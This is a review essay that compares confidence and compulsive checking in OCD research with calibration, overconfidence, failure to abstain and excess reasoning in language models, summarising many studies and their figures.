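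The threshold account explains why someone could hear a tone as well as anyone else and still ask for a repeat, and why stakes matter so much to patients. But people's memories of why they stopped may be inaccurate, and a person who has been unable to stop may conclude afterwards that the criteria must have been important. A high threshold alone also can't explain the pillbox result, because people who only demanded more certainty should still have reported that the check made them more confident.

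### Confidence that does not guide action

*Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* (Vaghi, Luyckx et al., 2017) presents the best evidence for decoupling. In the study, 24 patients with OCD and 25 controls played a game in which a particle flew from the centre of a circle to its edge. Before each flight, participants placed a bucket on the edge to catch the particle and rated their confidence of catching it from 1 to 100. The particles landed scattered around one spot, which jumped to a new place on average once in eight trials.

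The best policy is to move the bucket a long way after a jump and very little after ordinary scatter. The researchers measured each adjustment as follows:

learning rate = distance the bucket moved / distance by which it missed

Someone who misses by 20 degrees and then moves the bucket 10 degrees has a learning rate of 0.5. At a rate of 1, a person always moves the bucket to where the last particle landed and ignores everything that happened earlier. The patients averaged 0.52 and the controls 0.31. The patients' rates were higher after small, medium and large misses, and a few patients came close to 1.

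The patients' confidence, by contrast, fell after a jump and recovered as evidence about the new spot built up, much as it did in the controls and in a near-ideal statistical model of the task. The patients seemed to know when they had a good estimate, but they kept abandoning it to follow the latest particle.

Vaghi and colleagues then measured how well a change in confidence from one trial to the next predicted how far the person moved the bucket. The average coefficient was 0.05 in patients and 0.12 in controls. It was lower in patients with more severe symptoms (correlation −0.43). The researchers conclude that confidence and action can draw on the same beliefs separately, so one can be accurate while the other is inaccurate.

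The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to that person's own average and spread, so a patient whose confidence moved between 20 and 40 could produce the same "normal" curve as a control whose confidence moved between 60 and 80. The patients' confidence rose and fell at the right times, which rules out a signal that carries no information about this task. But the results don't show whether the level of confidence was right, so the patients could also have had a negative bias.

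The weaker coupling and the higher learning rate are also not entirely separate pieces of evidence. Confidence changes little after a small miss. If patients move the bucket a lot on those trials for any reason, including a habit of correcting every error, their bucket movements will follow confidence less closely. A strong reaction to errors could therefore cause the weaker coupling. Consistent with this, the patients' adjustments depended more than the controls' on the size of the last error, and less on the probability that the spot had really jumped.

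Moving a bucket too far also differs from failing to stop, because the task had a fixed number of trials and nobody could go on checking. The excessive movement resembles compulsive checking in that a small new doubt overrides a well-supported belief, but a study of how long patients deliberate would test failure to stop more directly.

*Atypical Action Updating in a Dynamic Environment Associated with Adolescent Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Marzuki et al., 2022) used the same kind of task with teenagers and supported only some of these findings. Those with OCD again had higher learning rates than the controls. Their confidence ratings were similar to the controls', and they adjusted their actions and confidence together just as much. They therefore overcorrected without the decoupling that was supposed to explain it. The difference between the studies might be due to age or length of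 illness, since years of compulsions could weaken the link between confidence and action.

Seow and Gillan (2020), in *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity*, gave the task to 437 people online. People who reported more OCD symptoms showed weaker coupling, as in the original study, but so did people who reported several other kinds of psychiatric symptom. A broad measure of compulsivity accounted for the overlap, and people who scored high on it were more confident than others. These results support a link between compulsivity and weaker coupling, but they make the link less specific to OCD and contradict the earlier finding of normal confidence.

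### Too little confidence in patients, too much in others

Studies usually find that people with OCD are less confident than healthy people, and *Abnormalities of Confidence in Psychiatry* (Hoven et al., 2019) reviews many of these studies. In the general population, however, highly compulsive people without a diagnosis tend to be overconfident. These results come from studies that used different tasks and recruited participants differently, which might explain the contrast.

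Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and highly compulsive people in the general population seem to differ in their confidence. In *Differences in Metacognitive Functioning Between Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Patients and Highly Compulsive Individuals from the General Population*, Hoven and colleagues (2023) gave both groups the same tests. The patients were underconfident and the highly compulsive people were overconfident, both about single decisions and about their overall performance.

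This is a serious problem for a simple bias account, which says that endless deliberation results from too little confidence. If overconfident people have the same trouble using their confidence to control what they do, low confidence can't be necessary for that trouble. Decoupling more easily explains how overconfident people can have it, because when confidence has little influence on behaviour, its level makes little difference to when a person stops.

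Patients' low confidence then needs another explanation. It may result from the disorder, since repeated checking makes even healthy people distrust their memory. People who doubt themselves may also be more likely to seek help, which would leave the confident ones undiagnosed. And many patients are anxious or depressed, either of which could lower confidence. Vaghi and colleagues excluded people with current depression, although their patients still reported more anxiety and low mood than the controls. This exclusion and the rescaling of the ratings might both help explain why they did not find the usual low confidence.

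But "compulsive" may mean different things in the two groups. A questionnaire score in the general population covers a range of habits and intrusive thoughts, and a high scorer may never have spent an hour checking the front door. The groups are similar mostly in how weakly their confidence is linked to their actions on laboratory tasks. If only the patients suffer from endless checking, their low confidence could still be part of its cause, but we could learn little about it from the overconfident group.

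A study of reminders adds to this doubt. Setting a reminder, like checking a lock, is a precaution against one's own mistakes, and people who trust their memory need it less. Boldt and colleagues (2025) found that higher compulsivity was associated with setting fewer reminders, and that overconfidence explained only part of this association (*Transdiagnostic Compulsivity Is Associated with Reduced Reminder Setting, Only Partially Attributable to Overconfidence*). The part explained by overconfidence fits the bias account, in which confidence still guides behaviour and people who feel surer take fewer precautions. The rest must have another source, which may be decoupling.

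Yet these highly compulsive people took too few precautions, which is closer to overclaiming than to a patient's repeated returns to the door. A weak link between confidence and action would not by itself determine whether a person takes too few precautions or too many, so a decoupling account must also include what controls the behaviour when confidence does not. In patients with OCD, that might be the most recent error, an old habit or a fear of causing harm.

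## What longer reasoning does to language models' confidence

Repeated checking makes people less sure of what they remember. Findings conflict on how more reasoning affects language models' confidence. One group of researchers found that reasoning brings a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy, but two other groups found that more reasoning can leave a model overconfident.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

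Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families. Each model answered up to 1,000 questions from each of six sets and rated its confidence using one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

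Two of the sets were trivia, where reasoning adds little to accuracy. On one of them, TriviaQA, the ordinary model Qwen2.5 got 71.8% right with a calibration error of 0.129. A version trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 got 72.7% right with an error of 0.042. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. Discrimination improved less in this pair, from 0.769 to 0.782.

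Qwen3 should provide the cleanest comparison because the same model can run with or without reasoning. However, the main tables list the same scores for its reasoning mode as for a different model, QwQ, in every column. At least one set of scores is probably a copying error.

Yoon and colleagues also cut reasoning traces off at every tenth of their length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence band. In reasoning models, calibration mostly improved steadily as the trace went on. In one example, the model gave the same correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every cutoff. Its confidence rose when it recalled another fact about him, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles.

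The researchers removed parts of the trace and asked the model again to see which parts mattered. Removing the alternatives and the backtracking raised the error on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered discrimination from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing only hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" raised the error to 0.109 but improved discrimination to 0.837. So the hedges seem to affect mainly how much confidence the model states, while considering alternatives also helps it tell right answers from wrong ones.

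Making a model continue after it had finished, by adding the word "Wait", did not reliably improve calibration.

### Larger reasoning budgets

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four reasoning models to answer questions and state their confidence as a percentage, and found them generally overconfident. They varied the depth of reasoning in two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The paper's abstract reports that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. On average, however, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration.

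The results behind the average differed between question sets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high depth raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which GPT-4 had made mistakes, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning depth. Calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from low to high depth. When every answer is wrong, calibration error equals average confidence, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers. But their confidence may have risen as much on questions they always got right, where the increase would have been justified.

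Mei and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Shynkaruk and Thompson in which people also became more confident when they had more time to think, even when their answers stayed the same. The stove experiments had the opposite result.

More reasoning can also lower a model's confidence if the model uses it to look for mistakes. One model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra, and it answered 1961 with 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969. Mei and colleagues gave the model's reasoning to a new session with a request to find flaws. The new response said the date rested on guesses about Serra's early career and gave it a 20% chance of being right. This kind of review improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude's worse. A request for flaws may simply lower confidence in every answer, which would improve an overconfident model's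 calibration even if the model could not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning limits from zero to 24,576 tokens. The model had to supply the missing confidence labels for 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which labels many of its findings with the experts' level of confidence, from low to very high. It got 41.7% right without reasoning, at most 45.0% with a small budget, 35.7% with 768 tokens, and 41.7% again with the maximum.

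Its labels were also too confident, by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with a limit of 384 tokens. On a second task, rating the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a limit of 320 tokens.

These labels are the model's estimates of how sure the experts are, not measures of its confidence in its own answer. It could choose "very high" while having little confidence in that choice. An inflated label still makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, but it does not show that the model's confidence signal has risen.

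### Why the findings differ

| Study | Models | How reasoning varied | What the confidence was about | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts | Present or absent; cut off at different points | The model's own answer | Better calibration, improving along the trace |
| Mei and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini | Low, medium or high depth | The model's own answer | Better on average; worse on SimpleQA and on persistent errors |
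| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Limits from 0 to 24,576 tokens | Experts' confidence in a statement | More overconfidence with a few hundred tokens |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers lengthened the reasoning. Yoon and colleagues mostly followed traces until the model stopped on its own, and found no reliable benefit from extending them further. Mei and colleagues let models that were already reasoning reason for longer. The first part of a trace may add real evidence, while later parts mostly repeat it. If repetition raises the model's confidence as new evidence would, that confidence will rise too far, as it does for the thinker with a gain above 1 in the worked example. But repetition late in a trace does not explain the climate result, where overconfidence grew within the first few hundred tokens.

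Calibration error also depends on accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident has an error of 30 points if it gets 60% right and 20 points if it gets 70% right. Its calibration improves even though its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. In Mei and colleagues' data, calibration error fell as accuracy rose in all four models, with correlations from −0.69 in Claude to −1 in Gemini. Better calibration on GPQA may therefore mean only that deeper reasoning produced more right answers.

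Equally accurate models can differ in overconfidence. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the ordinary versions of Qwen3 and EXAONE-3.5 both got 51.1% right on the trivia set NonambigQA, but Qwen3's calibration error was 0.403 and EXAONE-3.5's was 0.302. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (2026) reports that the difference depends on where a model's ability comes from. Partial or outdated memory caused much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or reasoning from supplied evidence.

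That might explain the poor results on SimpleQA. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, but it can bring up related material that makes a guess look better supported. Similarly, recalling extra wrong letters made Koriat's students surer that they knew the string.

### Confidence and readiness to commit

The confidence percentage a model states may reflect more than its estimate of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, the models saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the earlier rating predicted both this choice and whether the answer was right.

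The rating predicted the choice better in 15 of 16 tests, which covered four reasoning models and four question sets. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16. The probabilities that ordinary models gave their chosen answers showed no such difference on average.

A simple threshold could also produce this result. If a model commits whenever its rating is above 70%, the rating will predict the choice perfectly, even if it only roughly estimates correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probability could account for. In ordinary models, the remainder still predicted whether a model would commit (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether it was right (0.49, about chance). This test is less informative for reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer token captures little of their uncertainty.

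If longer reasoning makes a model readier to commit to an answer, its stated confidence could rise without any improvement in what it knows. Kumaran did not vary the length of reasoning, so this is untested. This possibility also complicates the search for a common cause of overconfidence and endless deliberation. Readiness to commit seems more likely to end a model's reasoning than its estimate of being right, and that readiness could be too high or too low even when the estimate is good.

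### More agreement on wrong answers

Reasoning also affects the confidence measure based on repeated samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, taking eight answers to each question. The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

collision = sum over wrong answers of *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

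Here *n* is the number of wrong samples and *n*ₐ is the number with a particular wrong answer *a*. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, four with the answer 12 and two with 15. The collision score is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. If all six had different answers, the score would be zero.

Reasoning raised the score in all ten comparisons. In the smaller model, for example, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA. Models make fewer errors when they reason, so the score might have risen only because the questions they still get wrong have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi checked this by using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. One comparison had too few such questions, but reasoning still raised the score in the other nine.

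When a reasoning model is wrong, its samples are therefore more likely to agree, which makes agreement a slightly less reliable sign that an answer is right. On the mathematics set, agreement separated the smaller model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. On the other four sets combined, the figures were 0.805 and 0.869. Agreement would still be a useful confidence signal, but a reasoning model would more often be confident in the answers it got wrong.

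### Questions that have no answer

A model can show both failures in one response to an unanswerable question if it reasons at length without getting anywhere and then confidently makes up an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out a necessary detail. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

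Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models usually do well. When a question lacked a necessary detail, they often made one up and used it to calculate an answer. Doubt appeared more often in their reasoning traces than in their final answers.

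The researchers also varied the reasoning limit of one of these models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit increased, accuracy on answerable questions rose, but the model abstained about as often on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and less often on another. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces followed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

In the main comparison, the models had to answer after about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Fan and colleagues found that s1.1 wrote 5,024 tokens on average when a school mathematics problem lacked a necessary number, so the limit probably interrupted many of its traces. Some of the inventions may have come from models that were still searching when they had to answer. But interruption was probably not the main cause, because a higher limit did not lead to more abstention.

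Fan and colleagues had another model check each step of the traces for doubt about whether the problem could be solved. Such doubt appeared in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces on the incomplete school problems, on average at about the second step, but the model declined only 16.5% of the problems. It appeared in all of s1.1's traces, and that model declined 16.0%. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" an average of about 45 times per trace on the incomplete problems and four times on complete ones.

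This at first looks like decoupling, since the model expresses the right doubt almost immediately but keeps reasoning and leaves the doubt out of its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

However, written doubt may be too common to be useful. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubt in the reasoning trace as abstention, models more often appeared to abstain on questions they should have answered. This was especially true of s1.1, whose developers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. If a model writes that almost every problem might be unsolvable, it is often right to ignore the remark. The weak-signal account would then fit the evidence as well as decoupling does. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers need to know how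 often the same models express this doubt about complete problems.

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may abstain much more often. But the gap had not closed in the Qwen3 model that Gu and colleagues tested in 2026, even after the model was trained on incomplete questions.

### Do models that overclaim also deliberate too long?

None of these studies reports a correlation between overclaiming and excess length, across models or across questions. The closest result is in *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which found that models state higher confidence when their reasoning is shorter. It also found that reasoning models say "I don't know" much less often on factual questions.

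Hard questions tend to produce both long traces and low confidence, so shorter traces can go with higher confidence even if extra reasoning on any one question raises it. The first finding therefore need not contradict Mei and colleagues, despite appearances, who found more confidence with deeper reasoning. Althoubi's results also suggest that difficulty matters. On competition mathematics, length separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in models with and without reasoning, with average AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.878.

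A shared confidence signal could also produce Zeng and colleagues' result. If models stop at lower confidence the longer they reason, as Ackerman's students did, their slowest answers will be their least confident. To reduce the influence of difficulty, researchers could sample many traces for the same question and check whether the shorter ones end with more confidence.

Fan and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison across seven reasoning models. The researchers gave the models school problems that included all the necessary information. GPT-4o answered these in about 200 tokens, so most of the length beyond that in the reasoning models' answers was probably unnecessary. The researchers also asked the models for the value of formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*).

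| Model | Average tokens on complete problems | Average tokens on undefined formulas | Undefined formulas declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 348 | 1,123 | 78% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,025 | 76% |
| o1-mini | 449 | 958 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 519 | 12,911 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 4,757 | 6% |
| s1.1 | 1,896 | 5,284 | 18% |
| QwQ | 1,896 | 7,937 | 0% |

The models that wrote more on complete problems declined fewer of the formulas, with a rank correlation of −0.94. This comparison uses two different kinds of question, which is more informative than measuring both behaviours on the same unanswerable question, where a model that never gives up will both write too much and fail to decline. Failing to decline is only a rough measure of overclaiming, since a model may state the assumption behind its answer. The lengths for s1.1 and QwQ are identical, which may be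 a copying error.

In the table, the models that overclaimed more also wrote more. The weak-signal account predicts this, because a model with a less informative signal should both overclaim more and take longer to stop. If models differed mainly in a constant bias, those that overclaimed most should have written least. The threshold account makes the same prediction if models differ mainly in how much confidence they require before stopping.

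But seven models is a small sample, and they are not independent. The three that wrote least and declined most came from OpenAI, and two of the others, s1.1 and the Qwen2.5 version, learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Training could have produced both habits without any shared signal. When Fan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to undefined formulas, it wrote more on school problems and declined fewer of the incomplete ones. It may have learned both habits by imitation.

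A larger survey could compare models from many developers, controlling for general ability. It could also test whether each model does the most unnecessary checking in the subjects where it overclaims most. A strong correlation would make completely unrelated causes less likely, but testing whether confidence controls when a model stops would require changing the confidence signal itself.

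## Why reasoning continues after an answer is reached

Reasoning models often reach their final answer well before they stop reasoning. They may continue because their confidence in the answer is low, because training has made checking a habit, or because they are stuck in a repetition loop. If low confidence is the main reason, overclaiming and endless deliberation are more likely to depend on the same confidence signal.

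### Finding the point where thought stops helping

Like Yoon and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues cut reasoning traces short to find out what a model would have answered earlier. Every 512 tokens, they copied the trace so far, ended the reasoning in the copy and had the model answer. The original trace continued, so they could compare each early answer with the final one.

Models often reach their final answer well before they stop reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five models on five sets of problems and found that between 41% and 52% of their reasoning tokens came after they first reached their final answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model solved a mathematics problem in 500 tokens and then wrote another 452 before stopping.

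In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark every place in a reasoning trace where the tested model stated a possible answer. Across eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens came after the first such answer. More than 90% of the later checks only confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Together, the checks raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. This gain is small, but a model can't predict which check will find a mistake.

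Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* that extra reasoning often lowers accuracy. They cut reasoning traces from six models about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy first reached its peak, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 points below the peak.

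The 9-point loss exaggerates the harm because it is measured from each trace's own peak, which can't be lower than its end, so traces that improve can't offset those that get worse. Suppose a model starts by guessing on a four-option question and gets 25% of its early answers right. If a quarter of its traces then settle on the right option and the rest on a wrong one, its overall accuracy is still 25%. But the method records a loss of at least 25 points in three traces out of four, or about 19 points on average. Guan and colleagues found the largest loss, 16.98 points, on GPQA, which consists of four-option questions. The loss was only 1.83 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

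Zhou and colleagues started from the first cutoff point in each reasoning trace at which a small model had a correct answer, regardless of how the trace ended. They had the model continue four times from each of the 379 starting points. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept the correct answer in all four continuations from 348 of the starting points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

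Graphs often show accuracy falling as reasoning gets longer because they usually average over the traces still running at each length, and traces on easy problems tend to finish early with the right answer. Suppose three of four traces have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the traces still running falls from 75% to 50%, even though no answer has changed.

In the small model, accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but the average dropped by 16.8 points because other traces finished and left the group. Zhou and colleagues tested six models and found the same cause wherever accuracy fell.

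They then calculated that a perfect stopping rule, which uses the answer key to stop each trace at its best point, would raise accuracy by only 1.8 points in the small model and 2.5 in a larger one, but would save 39% of the tokens. At least on competition mathematics, excess reasoning wastes many tokens but reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Is the model still in doubt?

If doubt keeps a model reasoning, the model should stop soon after it becomes confident. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (*Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, 2026) tracked the confidence of Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B through 480 reasoning traces on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Just before each "Wait" in a trace, they asked the model for a trial answer and measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

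This score was a useful guide to when to stop, because at higher scores the trial answer was more often right and further reasoning improved accuracy less. Yet Nemotron wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after the score first reached 95%, and many traces continued for more than 10,000.

This looks like decoupling, but there are other explanations. Nemotron's threshold for stopping might be above 95%. The count starts when the score first reaches 95% and ignores any later drop, so Nemotron's confidence might also have fallen again. The score is not a calibrated probability, as Hosseini and colleagues point out, so a score of 95% may still leave considerable doubt.

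The score might rise because the model has already written the answer several times. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text gave a higher final probability to answers that appeared more often in their reasoning. It concludes that the higher probability reflects commitment to the reasoning already written rather than lower uncertainty about whether the answer is correct.

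Other work connects checking with uncertainty. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) located the 5% of tokens in each trace where the model's uncertainty about what to write was highest. Many were words such as "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check". *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a small model was more uncertain when about to affirm its earlier reasoning than in its other reflections.

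A model can be uncertain about the next word without being uncertain about the answer. After finishing a sum, it might give "Wait" and "So" equal probability, because both often come next in the reasoning traces it learned from, and still give its total a probability of 99%.

Wrong answers provide better evidence that some checking reflects real doubt. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) searched 960 traces from a smaller Nemotron model for signs of trouble. Among traces of similar length, those that ended in a wrong answer contained more repeated calculations and contradictions. Announcements of a new approach were also more than four times as common in traces with wrong answers. The model may check more because it has detected a problem, though some of the checking may itself have caused the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues describe another possible source of doubt, a conflict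 between the model's first intuitive answer and its later reasoning.

### Checking as a habit

Kang and colleagues found that models check their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones, although doubt would normally lead to more checking on hard problems. Moore and Healy's theory could explain this finding, since it predicts underconfidence on easy questions. A simpler explanation is that the models have learned to check a few times whatever the problem.

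A training experiment shows that models can learn such a habit by imitation. Kang and colleagues collected correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets of equal total length by cutting the traces after the answer's first appearance, its second, and so on up to its sixth. They then trained two ordinary models on each set.

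Models trained on traces with more checking wrote longer traces themselves. Accuracy rose by 4.05 points from the training set with the least checking to the one with the most, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from the checks that followed. All the example answers were correct, so the models learned to check without seeing a check correct a final answer.

If a model keeps checking its answer because it habitually writes certain phrases, blocking those phrases should shorten the checking. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Is Thinking Enough?* using NoWait, a method that prevents a model from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm". With NoWait, Qwen3-32B used 24% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 83.3%. The drop was larger on Olympiad problems, from 69.0% to 65.8%. Most of the blocked checking was therefore unnecessary,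 but some of it was useful on hard problems.

A model's internal activity also contains information about how much longer the model will reason. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear formula that uses the activity at the end of each reasoning step to predict how many tokens remain. They interpret the prediction as a measure of difficulty, and the models' own difficulty ratings did tend to fall as they worked. But the formula was fitted to predict length, which would be just as predictable if a model were following a routine. The result also doesn't show that the activity tracks whether the answer is right.

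Huang and colleagues go further and argue that reasoning models contain an implicit signal for when to stop, but that the usual way of generating text hides it. Their search keeps several partial traces instead of extending just one, and favours those with the highest average log-probability over all their tokens. On 100 mathematics problems, a search with four partial traces raised a model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut the average response from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. In traces selected this way, the end-of-reasoning marker tended to rank first as soon as it appeared among the options.

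When the search favoured only the most probable latest token, responses shortened further, to 2,129 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%. The probability of the whole trace therefore contains useful information that ordinary generation misses. However, the result does not show that a model following a single trace has a signal that its answer is ready, because a search that compares several traces may simply find a better one.

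### Stopping the model from outside

An outside program can stop a model's reasoning once the model's confidence in an answer is high. In DEER, a method from 2025, when the model writes a word such as "Wait", the program prompts it for a trial answer and ends the reasoning if the answer's token probabilities are high enough. If the extra reasoning is only habit, stopping early should save tokens with little loss of accuracy.

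Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Think Just Enough*, tested DEER on three large models, and Hosseini and colleagues tested it on smaller ones.

| Test | Model | Problems | Accuracy without DEER | Accuracy with DEER | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Mathematics and science | 76.8% | 77.5% | 19% |
| Kim and colleagues | R1-Distill-32B | Mathematics and science | 66.8% | 68.2% | 18% |
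| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Mathematics and science | 80.3% | 78.8% | 31% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Nemotron-Nano-8B | AIME 2025 | 42.5% | 39.8% | 20% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Nemotron-Nano-8B | LiveCodeBench (coding) | 44.2% | 17.4% | 85% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Nemotron-Nano-8B | HumanEval (coding) | 89.7% | 47.1% | 86% |

DEER did little harm in mathematics and science, but it stopped Nemotron far too early on coding problems, probably because most of a program is predictable. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, of which 195 have a probability of 0.99 and five, the important choices, have a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.97, which would pass a threshold of 0.95. But if each important choice is right half the time, the chance that all five are right is only 3%.

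Besides the damage on code, DEER lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on simple school mathematics from 94.8% to 84.8% while cutting its tokens by 75%. Xiang and colleagues attribute DEER's losses to overconfidence, since models often give wrong answers high probabilities. If they are right, the stopping rule replaces excess reasoning with overclaiming, as the weak-signal account predicts for any increase in readiness to stop. But here an outside program uses the signal to stop the model, so the trade-off doesn't show that the same signal controls when the model normally stops.

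Asking the model whether its reasoning so far is sufficient to solve the problem seems to work better. Xiang and colleagues had Qwen3 models score this from 0 to 100 and stopped them only when the score was at the top of the scale. This saved between 28.9% and 34.9% of tokens in mathematics and science and changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. On LiveCodeBench, it more than halved the length with little loss of accuracy. They used different models from Hosseini and colleagues, so the comparison with DEER's collapse is indirect.

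Kim and colleagues stopped each model's reasoning once the model rated itself "almost certain". For Qwen3-32B, this cut token use by 19% and slightly raised accuracy, to 81.3%. The correlation between these ratings and a measure based on token probability at the same points was only 0.33, so the two measures could easily give different stopping points.

Zhou and colleagues got less encouraging results when they applied 44 versions of existing stopping rules to traces from their small model, counting the tokens that the trial answers used. Every version that saved tokens lost accuracy, by between 0.9 and 45.5 points. On mathematics, the main benefit of early stopping is that it saves tokens, and only a good rule does so without causing many more errors.

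### Problems the model can't solve

Without a give-up rule, a model can waste many tokens on problems it can't solve. To measure this waste, Wang and colleagues tested Conformal Thinking with and without its lower threshold on a mix of problems that Qwen3-8B could and could not solve within its token limit.

When three-quarters of the problems were solvable, the upper threshold alone produced most of the possible token savings. When half or fewer were solvable, many traces never reached it and ran to the token limit. Adding the lower threshold saved many of these tokens at similar accuracy. Reasoning mostly stopped at the upper threshold on solvable problems and at the lower one on unsolvable problems.

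Raising the model's confidence might also end these searches, but with wrong answers. Wang and colleagues point out a related weakness in a rule that stops when the answer no longer changes. The answer can stop changing because the model is stuck, not only because it has solved the problem.

Wang and colleagues set the thresholds using sample problems with known answers, so that the rates of wrong answers and of giving up needlessly should both stay below a limit the user chooses. The right thresholds varied with the model, the subject and how they measured confidence. A single threshold built into a model during training could easily be too high for some problems and too low for others.

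### Repetition loops

Some traces never end because the model repeats itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave AIME problems to several open models at different temperatures. Temperature sets how randomly the software chooses each token (a word or word piece), and at zero it always takes the most probable one. They counted a response as a loop if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

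All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, and smaller ones usually looped more. In a family of Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the smallest looped in 76% of responses and the largest in 37%. Distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model, could loop far more than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. The smaller model's rate rose from 13% on the easiest problems to 51% on the hardest.

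Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which imperfect learning causes loops, and test both by training small models to find paths through a network. In one network, the model moves from a start to a junction with five paths, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the move from the junction is along the correct path 70% of the time and back to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell which path is correct spreads the 70% evenly across all five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start is then the most probable move, so at temperature zero the model chooses it again and again. The trained model reached the goal in 5.48% of attempts, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

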